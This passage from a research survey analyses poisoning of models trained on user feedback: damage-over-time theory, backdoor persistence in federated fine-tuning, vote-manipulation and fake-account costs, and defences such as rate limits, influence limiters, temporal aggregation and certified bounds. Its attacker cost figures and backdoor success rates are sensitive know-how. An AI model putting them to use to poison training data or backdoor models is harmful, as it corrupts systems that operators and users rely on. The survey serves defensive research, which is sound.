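Halder and colleagues considered untargeted corruption that makes up a constant share ε of the training data, and derived how the damage changes with training time. They approximate late training as descent into a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Training converges quickly along the steep directions but slowly along the flat ones. With longer training, poison can move parameters far along the flat directions, because clean data have only a weak corrective effect there.

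Leaving out constant factors, the added loss on clean data after a further time T is roughly

ε Γ T^(−b) + ε Γ T^γ + ε T^(γ−β) + ½ ε² T^(2γ)

The first term comes from poison that the model absorbed before this period, and it fades with time. Γ measures the mismatch between what lowers the training loss and what lowers the loss on evaluation data. The exponent γ describes how fast the influence of poison grows, and β describes how fast the error left over from incomplete clean training shrinks. The theory assumes β is larger than γ.

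When Γ is large, which Halder and colleagues associate with smaller language models, the second term dominates at first, so the damage is proportional to the poison share and grows steadily with training time. Later the last term dominates and the damage grows faster, in proportion to ε²T^(2γ), so longer training never helps once the mismatch dominates.

When Γ is small, as they suggest for larger models, the damage first falls and then rises. For example, with β = 2, γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, and ignoring the terms with Γ, the added loss is about 0.001 at T = 1, 0.00015 at T = 10 and 0.005 at T = 100. Up to T = 10 the model benefits from learning more of the clean data, but after that the accumulated effect of the poison is larger. The turning point is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), so it comes later when the poison share is smaller. The damage at that point is proportional to ε^(2β/(β+γ)), here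 ε^(4/3), which is how the theory produces the non-integer powers seen in the experiments.

This result assumes that the bowl is a good approximation, that the flat directions follow a particular statistical pattern, and that training lasts about as long as it takes to reach the turning point. Halder and colleagues found evidence for the pattern in one model with 168 million parameters, and they present the link to language models as a hypothesis. They measured general quality, so the theory does not predict whether a backdoor or a false fact would succeed.

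The theory also describes the effect of how long poison has been arriving, but it does not identify the best moment to send a fixed amount. Only the first term resembles forgetting, and it shrinks as a power of time rather than exponentially. This power-law decay matches the slow fading in Pythia better than the one-parameter filter does.

### Timing across successive rounds

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fine-tuned a language model over successive rounds and varied the round in which poison enters. Souly and colleagues varied the poison's position within a single run. Cui and colleagues followed a backdoor through two later rounds but always planted it before release.

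The closest experiments used other kinds of model or training. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* poisoned one task in a sequence of image-recognition tasks and measured accuracy immediately afterwards and at the end of the sequence. The attack usually harmed the poisoned task most, but accuracy also fell on earlier and later tasks.

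*BadGCL* (2026) planted a backdoor in the first of 20 tasks for a model that learns from networks of linked items. When the model trained on that task again without an attack, at the fifth, tenth or fifteenth position, the backdoor's success rate rose again. In the forgetting model, by contrast, honest data can only reduce the effect of a false report. Feedback on common subjects recurs regularly, so a similar effect in language models would help an early attacker.

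In federated learning, *SPA* (2025) compared attacking in the first ten rounds of a 100-round window with attacking in the last ten, and found the attack effective in both cases. The attack was designed to persist, which makes timing less important. *BackFed* (2025) tested a powerful federated attack on two small language models, with attackers controlling 10% of the participating devices. The backdoors still worked more than 95% of the time 200 rounds after the attack stopped.

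To test this directly for user feedback, researchers would give an attacker a fixed number of false ratings, vary the round in which they are submitted, and measure the model after every round. The test would also need honest users who respond to the changed model, because their later ratings might correct the false ones, leave their effect unchanged, or provide the contrast that makes them effective.

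## 2007 to 2026: Rate limits, account checks and waiting periods

Operators can limit the harm from false feedback without knowing which feedback is false. There are four kinds of limit:

- A frequency cap limits how many submissions one account can make in a given period.
- A size cap limits how much any single submission can count.
- A time limit restricts how long an attacker has to act, for example by ignoring new accounts for a month or by stopping one month's data from affecting the whole system.
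- A movement limit restricts how far the model can change in one update.

### What the limits do to a simple learner

The one-dimensional learner from the 2018 worked example shows why these limits work best together. Its position d runs from the truth, at 0, to the attacker's target, at 1. Suppose the attacker controls a share ρ of the feedback and sends the value a, while honest users send 0. The average feedback is then ρa, so the update becomes

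d(t+1) = (1 − h) d(t) + h ρ a(t)

With a constant a, the learner settles at d = ρa. If the system accepts no value above A, the attacker can therefore never hold it further from the truth than

ρ × A

With a 5% share, this limit is 0.05 if the system accepts only values in the honest range, where A = 1. If it accepts values ten times larger, the same share can move the learner by 0.5, halfway to the target. A frequency cap reduces ρ but not A, so the system also needs a size cap. Star ratings already have one, but a reward such as viewing time has no natural maximum. Unlike the 2023 formula with C/ρ, this bound holds however few resources manipulation takes.

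A movement limit slows an attack but doesn't change where the learner settles. With h = 0.02 and an attacker who has a 5% share and submits values of 10, the learner reaches 0.45 after 114 updates if there is no limit. If each update can move the learner by at most 0.001, this takes 450 updates, which gives the operator more time to notice. But the limit also slows recovery through honest feedback. After the attack stops, the learner needs 400 updates to return to 0.05, compared with 109 without the limit.

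Capping the size of each submission's pull on the learner during training, before averaging, works better against extreme values. With a cap of 1, the honest 95% and the false 5% balance at about 0.05 instead of 0.5.

### Many accounts run by one person

The main weakness of a frequency cap is that one person can run many accounts, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose 10,000 honest users send an average of one report a day each, and the cap is ten reports per account per day. An attacker with one account can supply about 0.1% of the feedback and would need 53 accounts to supply 5%. Without the cap, one account could reach 5% by sending about 530 reports a day. The cap therefore makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

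*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives a formula for this expense. It concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The votes affect a ranking and do not train a model, but the accounting is similar:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

Here N is the number of actions the attack needs, m is the number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action, and the one-time cost of building a tool that recognises which model wrote an answer. The researchers estimated that the tool would cost $440, almost the whole expense of attacking a site with no defences.

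In attacks simulated with 1.7 million real votes, raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. It also took 206,000 prompts, because the attacker had to keep asking until the site happened to show the right model. A cap on prompts can therefore restrict this attacker much more than a cap on votes. Raising the lowest-ranked target by four places took only 381 votes, partly because such models had received fewer honest votes.

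Accounts are cheap in many countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reports what vendors charge to pass the text-message check that many sites require for a new account. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. Combining these prices with the 206,000 prompts gives a rough cost for the accounts alone:

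| Prompts allowed per account | Accounts needed | Cost at the US price | Cost at the Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 206 | $54 | $1,016 |
| 100 | 2,060 | $536 | $10,156 |
| 10 | 20,600 | $5,356 | $101,558 |

The lower price usually applies, because on many platforms an attacker can register an account in one country and use it in another. The real cost could still be higher, since verification sometimes fails. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's worked more than 90% of the time.

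A well-organised group could obtain even the largest number of accounts in the table. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The campaigns aimed to copy Claude's abilities rather than poison its training, but a similar network could also submit ratings. If 20,000 accounts each sent one false "Love" to a system like Meta's, and the training set also contained 100,000 honest ones, the false ones would make up a sixth of the positive examples.

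No account in that example would exceed even the strictest frequency cap, so the operator has to recognise that the accounts are linked. Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing in one of the campaigns. An operator who can group accounts by such signs can apply one cap to the whole group.

Removing a group's feedback can leave few ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied an open system for rating AI agents that prevents an agent's registered owner from rating it. The study looked for reviewer accounts with a shared source of funds and recalculated each agent's score without the suspicious ratings. The main effect was to leave many agents with no valid ratings, rather than to change their scores.

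Giving new accounts less weight has the same weakness as a frequency cap. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a protocol for knowledge bases shared by AI agents in which every new account starts at a minimum weight. An attacker's total influence still grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and enough of them can outweigh established contributors. New accounts must also wait before they can gain more weight, but the paper calls this a weak barrier against patient attackers. An attacker may not have to wait, because some of the vendors in the Cambridge study resell existing accounts.

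### Influence that raters have to earn

Instead of rewarding age, an operator can reward accuracy. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), summarise a method of this kind that they first published in 2007. Their influence limiter is designed for a system that predicts how much a particular user will like an item, based on other people's ratings. It works as follows:

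1. When a rater scores an item, the system records how much this changes its prediction for the user.
2. If the user later rates the same item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction more or less accurate.
3. The rater gains credit for reducing the error and loses credit for increasing it.
4. On the next item, the system reduces the rater's influence so that the greatest harm the rating could do is no more than the credit earned so far plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

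The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts to guard against, and c, the total net damage to tolerate. Each account can do at most c/n more harm than good, so n accounts together can do at most c in net damage. An attacker can gain credit with accurate ratings and then use it to submit false ones, but the accurate ratings will have improved the predictions by almost as much as the false ones worsen them.

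This protection also affects honest newcomers, because the system initially ignores most of what they contribute. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). A simplified example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the worst possible rating does 1 unit of harm at full weight, and every honest rating would do 0.1 units of good. A rater's weight equals the current allowance, so each honest rating increases it by 10%. With c = 1 and n = 100, the weight starts at 0.01 and reaches full strength after 49 ratings. With n = 10,000, it starts at 0.0001 and takes 97 ratings. Guarding against a hundred times as many accounts therefore only about doubles the newcomer's wait.

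Resnick and Sami also proved that any system with the same protection must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information proportional to log(n/c) from each honest rater, because an informed newcomer looks much like someone guessing at random until the system has seen many ratings. If the number of fake accounts has no limit, a robust system has to discard everything honest raters contribute, which makes its recommendations useless. The influence limiter therefore still needs some outside check on how many accounts one person can open.

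Two assumptions make the method hard to transfer to language models. It needs a later rating from the user to judge each earlier one, and in a chatbot nobody may provide a reliable later judgement, as is often the case. The operator could ask trusted annotators to check a sample, but raters would then gain influence more slowly. The method also counts only the immediate change in a prediction, not the effect on later predictions. In the one-dimensional learner with h = 0.02, the immediate effect of a false report is a fiftieth of its total effect over all later steps. A bound on immediate damage could therefore miss most of the harm to a model that keeps learning.

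### Limiting how long an attack can last

Limits on the number of false examples offer little protection if an attacker can create as many accounts as they like. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed limits on time instead. Every example has a timestamp showing when it became available, and they describe an attack with two measures:

- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
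- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Earliness and duration both include the first and last periods. If data collection ends in December and the attacker poisons data in September and October, the earliness is four months and the duration is two. During those two months, the attacker may add or remove any number of examples.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, suits a system that collects data continuously and updates its model in rounds. Each period, the operator trains a new classifier on only the last n periods of data. To classify an input, the system takes a majority vote of the latest k classifiers. For example, monthly updates with n = 1 and k = 24 let two years of data contribute to each answer, but one month's data can change only one of the 24 votes.

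This gives a robustness certificate, a proven upper bound on what an attacker can do. Suppose 19 classifiers choose the correct category and five choose another. An attacker who poisons six consecutive months can change at most six votes, so the correct category still wins by at least 13 to 11. Seven months could produce a tie. If each classifier instead learns from three months of data, a poisoned month affects three classifiers, and an attack lasting τ months can change up to τ + 2 votes. With the same 19 to 5 vote, the correct category is then guaranteed to win only if the attack lasts at most four months.

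Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 HuffPost headlines published between February 2012 and December 2017. The task was to sort headlines into 41 categories, and each month's model could use only headlines from earlier months. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. With n = 1 and k = 24, temporal aggregation lost little accuracy. For a sizeable share of the headlines, it guaranteed the correct answer against attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months in advance, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. The certificate was applied to clean data, so these guarantees hold for any attack within the time limits.

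Using more classifiers made the system more robust but slightly less accurate, because older data become outdated. The effect of older data varied by subject. When a single classifier learned from the last 12 months of data instead of the last month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. Classifiers trained on old data are therefore a poor safeguard on subjects that change quickly. The computing needed can be modest, since the operator trains only one new classifier per period and the classifiers can share most of their parameters.

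The guarantee depends on timestamps that the attacker cannot set directly. The attacker may choose when to post something, or block an honest example and submit it again later, but cannot give a new example an old date. For user feedback, companies can meet this condition by recording on their own servers when each rating arrives. For material collected from the web, they may have to rely on dates from other sites or on the time they first saw it. Old accounts don't help an attacker, because the certificate uses the date of the feedback, not the age of the account.

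Two other conditions restrict its use. First, each classifier must learn only from its own periods. Continual fine-tuning breaks this condition because each round starts from the current parameters, so poison from one round could reach every later model and change all the votes. An operator could avoid this by fine-tuning a separate copy of the same trusted model for each period. Second, majority voting needs answers that match exactly, and language models rarely write the same text twice.

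A short attack can still be dangerous without a defence of this kind. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* points out that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. In continual learning, an attacker who is active during one task may control much of the data the model learns from at that time, even if this is a small share of the data over the model's lifetime. Temporal aggregation can also fail, because a steady attack lasting more than a year can change a majority of 24 monthly votes.

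### Holding feedback back before training

A waiting period can also apply to the feedback itself. The operator holds each submission for a fixed time, removes any that show signs of manipulation, and then trains on the rest. The delay lets the operator compare submissions that seem harmless separately but suspicious together, and delete a whole campaign before it affects the model. It also makes an adaptive attacker wait to find out whether an attack is working.

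Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, calculated how a delay changes the incentive to mislead a learner. They considered a self-interested participant, such as a buyer who refuses a fair price today so that the seller's algorithm will offer lower prices later. The participant receives between 0 and 1 in each round and discounts later rounds by a factor γ. If the learner ignores each action for D rounds, deception can bring no benefit before then. The benefit afterwards is worth at most

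γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D / (1 − γ)

The participant will therefore never give up more than this amount now to deceive the learner. With γ = 0.9, a delay of about 50 rounds reduces the limit to 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the same limit requires a delay of about 760 rounds. The formula gives no limit for a participant who does not discount the future, such as an attacker with a deadline objective. Such an attacker can send the false feedback earlier if they know how long the delay is.

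Delays also slow learning when the feedback is honest. The simplest method in the paper runs D copies of the learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply the regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues found that processing feedback in batches often adds to the regret instead of multiplying it. Their analysis covers choices such as prices and the placement of guards, but not the training of language models.

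If an operator holds ratings for a week before training a model on them, complaints about a new fault also take a week to reach the training data. If the operator misses an attack during the waiting period, false feedback keeps entering training for a week after the attacker stops. An operator who uses delays therefore needs a faster way to correct the model, such as restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT‑4o in April 2025.

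*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) studied 17 Wikipedia language editions that began to hold edits from new or anonymous users until a trusted volunteer approved them. It compared the year before the change with the year after and found that the number of bad edits readers could see fell by 1.27 standard deviations overall, and by 1.78 for users without accounts. There was some evidence that these users contributed less, but the side effects were moderate at most.

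Review also takes work, and the Wikimedia Foundation's projects stopped adopting the review system in new places in 2017, partly because of the staffing it required. Reviewing ratings would be harder still, because a single thumbs-up contains almost nothing to inspect. A volunteer can see that an edit has damaged an article, but a reviewer of ratings would have to look for patterns across many of them.

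An operator can also publish less precise results. The Chatbot Arena study proposed identifying attackers by comparing their votes with those of typical users. An attacker could avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model was not involved. In simulations, publishing a slightly altered ranking made attackers who followed it easier to detect. Larger alterations improved detection but made the ranking less useful to everyone else.

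### When a hundred examples are enough

The near-constant counts in backdoor experiments show that some attacks depend on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share, so a small share can do more harm than the bound ρ × A suggests. With votes, a poison share of 1% was enough for Hillel and colleagues to make a model accept false financial news in most multiple-choice tests, although the same share would move the one-dimensional learner by at most 0.01.

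Honest votes on recipes or code do little to correct a false claim about a company. The relevant share is therefore the attacker's share of feedback on that subject, which may be close to 100% if the subject is narrow.

A frequency cap gives little protection in that case. If each poisoned example takes one vote and the cap is ten votes a day, one account can submit 100 poisoned examples in ten days, and ten accounts can submit them in one day. Verifying ten accounts costs about $2.60 at the average US price. The cap also forces a single account to spread its votes over time, but spreading out the poisoned examples did not weaken the attacks on Llama.

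Caps should help more against attacks that need many examples, such as attempts to change a model's open-ended answers about facts. An attacker who needs several thousand votes has to buy more accounts or spread the attack over a longer period, and both make detection more likely.

Limiting how many similar examples enter each training round, whoever sent them, may be more useful against narrow attacks. Meta's limit on the share of conversations from any one character works in a similar way, although Meta did not test it against attackers. But such a limit also removes honest feedback when many people suddenly care about the same subject.

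### Tests of caps in fine-tuning

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the effect of per-account caps when a language model learns from user feedback. Researchers often recommend caps without testing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, for example, advises website owners to require logins and limit how often people can post. It also advises model developers to compare copies of a page over time and treat newly added comments as riskier.

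The closest experiments come from federated fine-tuning, where the participating devices or organisations are called clients. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied honest clients that had unknowingly collected some poisoned data, using ten clients and two language models with 7 billion parameters. The backdoor worked in more than 70% of tests when 2% of every client's data was poisoned, and in 93% to nearly 100% when 10% was poisoned.

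Concentrating the poison in a few clients was less effective than spreading it across all ten. When 10% of one client's data was poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it worked in over 60% of tests, and those four held twice as much poison in total as all ten did with 2% poisoned in each. An attacker with many accounts can also spread false feedback thinly, and a limit on each source encourages this.

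Zhao, Hu and Liu also tested Krum and FreqFed, two defences that detect unusual updates. Both kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed once most clients did, because poisoned updates were no longer unusual.

FreqFed did much worse in another study, *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which attackers controlled up to four of ten clients and the updates those clients sent. In one test on a Llama model, a backdoor that produced negative answers worked 71% of the time without a defence and 66% with FreqFed. The honest clients' data may explain part of the difference. All clients had similar data in the main experiments by Zhao, Hu and Liu, but Chen and colleagues gave them different mixtures. This makes honest updates more varied, so unusual ones are harder to recognise. Real users' feedback also varies widely.

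Chen and colleagues therefore looked for clients that agreed with each other too closely. Attackers with the same goal tend to send similar updates, while honest clients with different data do not. Their method reduced the success rate in that test to zero, and across their experiments it wrongly excluded an average of 2.33% of honest clients. The same idea could help find groups of fake accounts, but ratings contain much less information than model updates, and thousands of honest users may agree because an answer is good. The method also assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients. Attackers could exceed that share with cheap accounts if the operator treats each account as a separate client.

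## 2020 to 2026: Random errors, added noise and proofs of robustness

Defences that look for unusual feedback work less well when honest feedback varies widely. Some of that variation is label noise, the accidental errors of honest users, which mostly helps an attacker. Noise that the defender adds on purpose can support a proof of robustness, but only in some designs.

### How honest errors affect an attack

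Honest errors weaken the signal that an attacker has to overcome. Suppose every label should be +1, honest users send −1 by mistake with probability q, and an attacker with a share ρ of the feedback always sends −1. The average label is then

(1 − ρ)(1 − 2q) − ρ

A linear learner's answer reverses when this average falls below zero, which happens when ρ exceeds (1 − 2q)/(2 − 2q):

| Honest error rate | Share the attacker needs |
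|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 40% | 17% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and they assume that errors are equally likely on every example. If people make more mistakes on difficult questions, an attacker needs a smaller share on those questions.

Honest users' errors can also hide an attack. Suppose 1,000 honest users report on a spam message and 10% of them wrongly mark it "not spam". Wrong reports will average 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. An operator who raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average would miss up to 28 false reports, or 2.8% of the honest total. With 100,000 honest reports, the same rule would miss about 285, or less than 0.3%. But the operator must know the usual error rate precisely. If it drifts between 9% and 11% from day to day, about 1,000 false reports could pass as normal variation.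 In related federated experiments by Chen and colleagues, a detector of unusual updates did little when honest clients had different kinds of data.

The same errors can make it harder for an attacker to plan. Suppose the attacker in the smaller example sends 15 false reports a day and sees only the resulting model. The difference in the number of honest errors between two days has a standard deviation of about 13, so comparing one day with the attack to one day without it gives only weak evidence of the attack's effect. The attacker would need about four such comparisons before the effect was twice its standard error.

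An attacker who knows the learning rule and sees every example loses much less. In the one-dimensional learner with quadratic costs, random errors that average out add the same amount to the attacker's cost whatever the attacker does, so the best rule for choosing each action stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 theorem also suggests a modest effect. If every input can arrive with either label, the stream has twice as many distinct examples, and the attacker needs about twice as many observations for the same guarantee.

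### Randomised smoothing: noise followed by a vote

Randomised smoothing began as a defence against small changes to the input of a finished classifier. The defender adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If one class wins by a wide margin, no small change to the image can alter the result. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes how he and his co-authors moved the noise to the training labels. They treated training and prediction as one function, which takes a set of labels and returns an answer to one test question:

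1. The defender converts every input to a list of features, using a method that does not depend on the labels an attacker might have changed.
2. The defender flips each training label at random with probability q.
3. A classifier trained on these noisy labels answers the test question.
4. The final answer is the one that wins most often over all possible random flips.
5. The winning margin determines how many labels an attacker could have changed without altering the final answer.

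A simplified calculation, looser than the published bound, shows how step 5 works. Changing one label changes the probability of any particular set of noisy labels by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q. If the losing answer has a share s of the vote, changing r labels can raise its share to at most s · ((1 − q)/q)^r. The winner is safe while this is below one half:

| Flip probability q | Safe label changes if s = 0.03% | Safe label changes if s = 10^(−20) |
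|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 53 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 111 |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same vote, but it also makes the vote closer and the classifier less accurate.

The columns also show why it matters how the defender measures the vote. Training 10,000 classifiers and finding that all of them agree only shows, with 95% confidence, that the losing share is below about 0.03%. It would also take an impractical amount of computing. Rosenfeld and his co-authors avoided both problems by using least-squares classification, in which the answer depends on a weighted sum of the labels:

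α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ ≥ ½

The weights α depend only on the training inputs and the test input, so the defender calculates them once. Under random flips, the terms of the sum are random and independent, so a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the losing share without sampling. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) emphasises that this guarantee is certain, whereas earlier smoothing guarantees held only with high probability.

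In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, an undefended neural network did worse than random guessing once 4% of the training labels were false. At that level, the smoothed classifier was guaranteed to classify 75% of the test images correctly. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses a different set of labels to flip for each test image.

The certificate applies to one answer at a time, which Rosenfeld suggests is more useful for decisions such as granting a loan or parole. It proves that an attacker did not change the answer, but the answer could still be wrong because of honest errors. The method also assumes that the attacker changes only labels, so the certificate does not cover any effect of the attack on the inputs. Such an effect occurs if false labels in one round change the model, and the new model changes which examples users see and rate in the next.

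### A bound on the harm from an adaptive attacker

Bose and colleagues considered an attacker who sees the whole history of an online learner, including its parameters. At each step, the learner receives the attacker's example with probability ε and an honest one otherwise. The attacker may choose any example from a permitted set. The objective is the long-run average harm:

ρ = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) · E[ ℓ(θ(1)) + ℓ(θ(2)) + … + ℓ(θ(T)) ]

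Here ℓ measures the harm done by a given set of parameters. The running objective is not discounted, so damage during any finite early period does not affect the average.

The problem can be written as a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns, even though the attacker can react to every update. If the attacker follows a fixed rule for long enough, the model settles into a steady state in which each combination of parameters and attacker's action occurs a fixed fraction of the time. These fractions are the unknowns. The average harm is the sum of the harm at each combination multiplied by its fraction. The constraint is that one more update must leave the distribution of parameters unchanged.

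There are infinitely many combinations, so nobody can solve this program directly. Bose and colleagues used its dual, a related problem whose every permitted solution gives an upper limit on the original one. The dual assigns a number λ(θ) to every set of parameters. For any choice of the function λ,

average harm ≤ the maximum, over θ and the attacker's example, of [ ℓ(θ) + E λ(θ′) − λ(θ) ]

where θ′ is the model after the next update. In a steady state, λ has the same average before and after an update, so the two added terms cancel on average. The average harm therefore equals the average of the expression in brackets, which cannot exceed its maximum. Because the maximum covers every action at every state, the limit holds for any adaptive attacker within the rules. A poor choice of λ gives a loose bound but never a false one.

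For example, let the one-dimensional learner's honest examples equal 0, let the attacker send any value between −1 and 1 with probability 0.05, and let h = 0.02. The harm is the squared error d², and λ(d) = c · d². Computing the maximum gives a bound of 0.0052 for c = 30, 0.0034 for c = 44 and 0.0052 for c = 100. The average squared error therefore cannot exceed 0.0034. An attacker who sends 1 at every opportunity achieves 0.0030, so the true worst case lies between 0.0030 and 0.0034.

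Bose and colleagues also chose quadratic functions for λ, which turns the search for the best bound into a convex problem that standard software can solve for simple learners. They then chose the learner's settings by minimising, over a collection of related tasks, the ordinary loss plus κ times the worst-case loss certified by the bound. A larger κ puts more weight on robustness.

In this model, the attacker chooses what to send but not when, because the chance of supplying the next example is always ε. The guarantee therefore does not cover an attacker who saves false feedback for one burst. It also does not cover an attacker with a deadline objective, because a limit on the long-run average does not limit the harm at a single moment.

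### Tests on images and on a reward model

For image classification, Bose and colleagues used pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They converted each image to features with a pretrained network, then reduced the features to the 30 directions with the most variation. The online learner was a regularised linear classifier that minimised the hinge loss, which is zero when the answer is right by a sufficient margin and otherwise rises linearly. For the test on 1s and 7s, they chose the learning rate and regularisation using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9.

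Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for poison shares of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and simulated three attacks. Two used the gradient to find a harmful example, one in a single large step and the other in several small steps. The third flipped the label of an arbitrary example. The loss under every attack stayed below the certificate, as the theorem requires. They present these results as graphs without stating the values.

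They also applied the method to HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers with human scores for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They used the language model BERT to convert each prompt and answer into features, again reduced these to 30 directions, and trained a linear reward model on the scores. The chosen settings had lower certificates than the comparison settings for both helpfulness and correctness, and simulated attacks did more damage to the comparison learner. This is the closest the work comes to feedback on language models, but it does not train a language model on the rewards.

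The comparison on images and HelpSteer gives little indication of how much an operator would gain, because Bose and colleagues describe the "No Defense" settings in their accepted version as arbitrarily chosen. A developer would normally tune these settings for accuracy, and the tests do not show how robust a learner tuned that way would be.

The defence in these experiments is regularisation. With strength σ, it keeps the length of the parameter vector below 1/σ, which is 333 for the weakest setting tested and 17 for the strongest. It also limits how much the attacker can directly change the parameters. Each example has a length of at most 1, so if a share ε of the examples is poisoned, they can contribute at most ε/σ to the parameters on average in the steady state. With a 5% share, this is 16.7 for the weakest setting and 0.8 for the strongest. Strong regularisation also limits what the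 model learns from honest examples, so the method balances the certificate against ordinary loss.

### Does added noise help when the model estimates an average?

Bose and colleagues describe a different defence for a learner that estimates the mean of a stream of data. After each example, the learner moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards that example and adds random noise with variance S, scaled by η. They tuned S on ten randomly drawn 20-dimensional distributions and tested it on 50 others. They report that the learner performed much better with the noise than without it, across several learning rates and shares of poisoned data.

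Their own formula does not explain this gain. Noise enters the bound only through the term

η² · Trace(A S)

where A is the matrix in the quadratic function λ. In one dimension, this is simply η²AS. The bound is valid only if A is at least 1/(η(2 − η)), so noise adds at least

η S / (2 − η)

to the certified squared error. With η = 0.1 and S = 1, that is 0.053. No other term or condition in the formula depends on S, so the lowest bound always has S = 0. The tuning procedure minimises this bound plus a penalty that also rises with S. As printed, it should therefore choose no noise.

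Noise raises the certificate, and the bound is not misleading in this respect, because noise cannot reduce the actual harm done by the best attacker at any step or over the whole stream. For that attacker, future harm is a bowl-shaped function of the current error, since the update is linear and the harm is quadratic. Random shifts to either side on a bowl raise the average height. If an attacker always pushes the same way, the noise adds exactly ηS/(2 − η) to the average squared error.

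The proof in the appendix doesn't explain how noise would help, and neither does *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a plain-language summary from ServiceNow, a co-author's company. The appendix also understates the harm from noise when there is no attack. It gives this as η²S in one dimension, which leaves out what remains of earlier doses of noise. The correct value is ηS/(2 − η), about five times as large when η = 0.1. One term in the printed condition for a valid bound also has the wrong sign, and no values can satisfy the condition as written. The program that produced the graphs must therefore differ from the printed formula.

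The reported gain may come from another difference in the program, or from a simulated attacker that did not respond optimally. Noise can disrupt a particular attack even though it cannot reduce the worst case. Running the published code with S = 0 against a stronger attacker would help distinguish these explanations. Until then, the mean-estimation result is not good evidence for adding noise.

Noise has a different role in randomised smoothing, where the defender adds it to the labels of many hypothetical training runs and takes a vote across them. The vote removes most of the randomness from the final answer, which then changes only gradually as labels change. The mean estimator already responds gradually to each example, and its noise goes directly into the one model in use, with no vote to remove it.

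### Correcting preference training for random errors

In preference training, a random error reverses which of two answers the data record as better. If the operator knows that this happens with probability p, a corrected loss can remove the effect on average:

corrected loss = [ (1 − p) · loss(recorded preference) − p · loss(reversed preference) ] / (1 − 2p)

When each preference flips independently with probability p, the expected value of this expression is exactly the loss on the true preferences. If people record one answer as better in a share s of comparisons, the corrected loss teaches the model a share of

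(s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For example, if everyone truly prefers answer A and 10% of the records are wrong, then s = 0.9 and the corrected share is 1.

The correction fails when an attacker chooses the flips. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern one product. Honest users all prefer the accurate answer, but an attacker reverses 80 of those 100 comparisons, leaving only 20% in favour of the accurate answer. There are no other errors, so the overall error rate is 0.8%. Even if the operator knows this rate exactly, the correction changes the 20% to (0.2 − 0.008)/(1 − 0.016), or 19.5%, which is slightly worse than no correction. If the 80 errors had fallen at random across the dataset, the correction would have removed their expected effect.

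The correction also makes each recorded preference count for more. In the simple linear form of DPO described below, reversing one preference changes the gradient of the corrected loss 1/(1 − 2p) times as much as in ordinary DPO. The factor is 1.25 for p = 0.1 and 2.5 for p = 0.3. Honest preferences also count for more, so this does not by itself give the attacker an advantage, but the correction cannot reduce the influence of a flip the attacker chooses.

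Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) make the same distinction between random errors and labels flipped deliberately in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They note that earlier research on robust preference training mainly dealt with random noise or changes in the kind of data.

### Choosing which preferences to reverse

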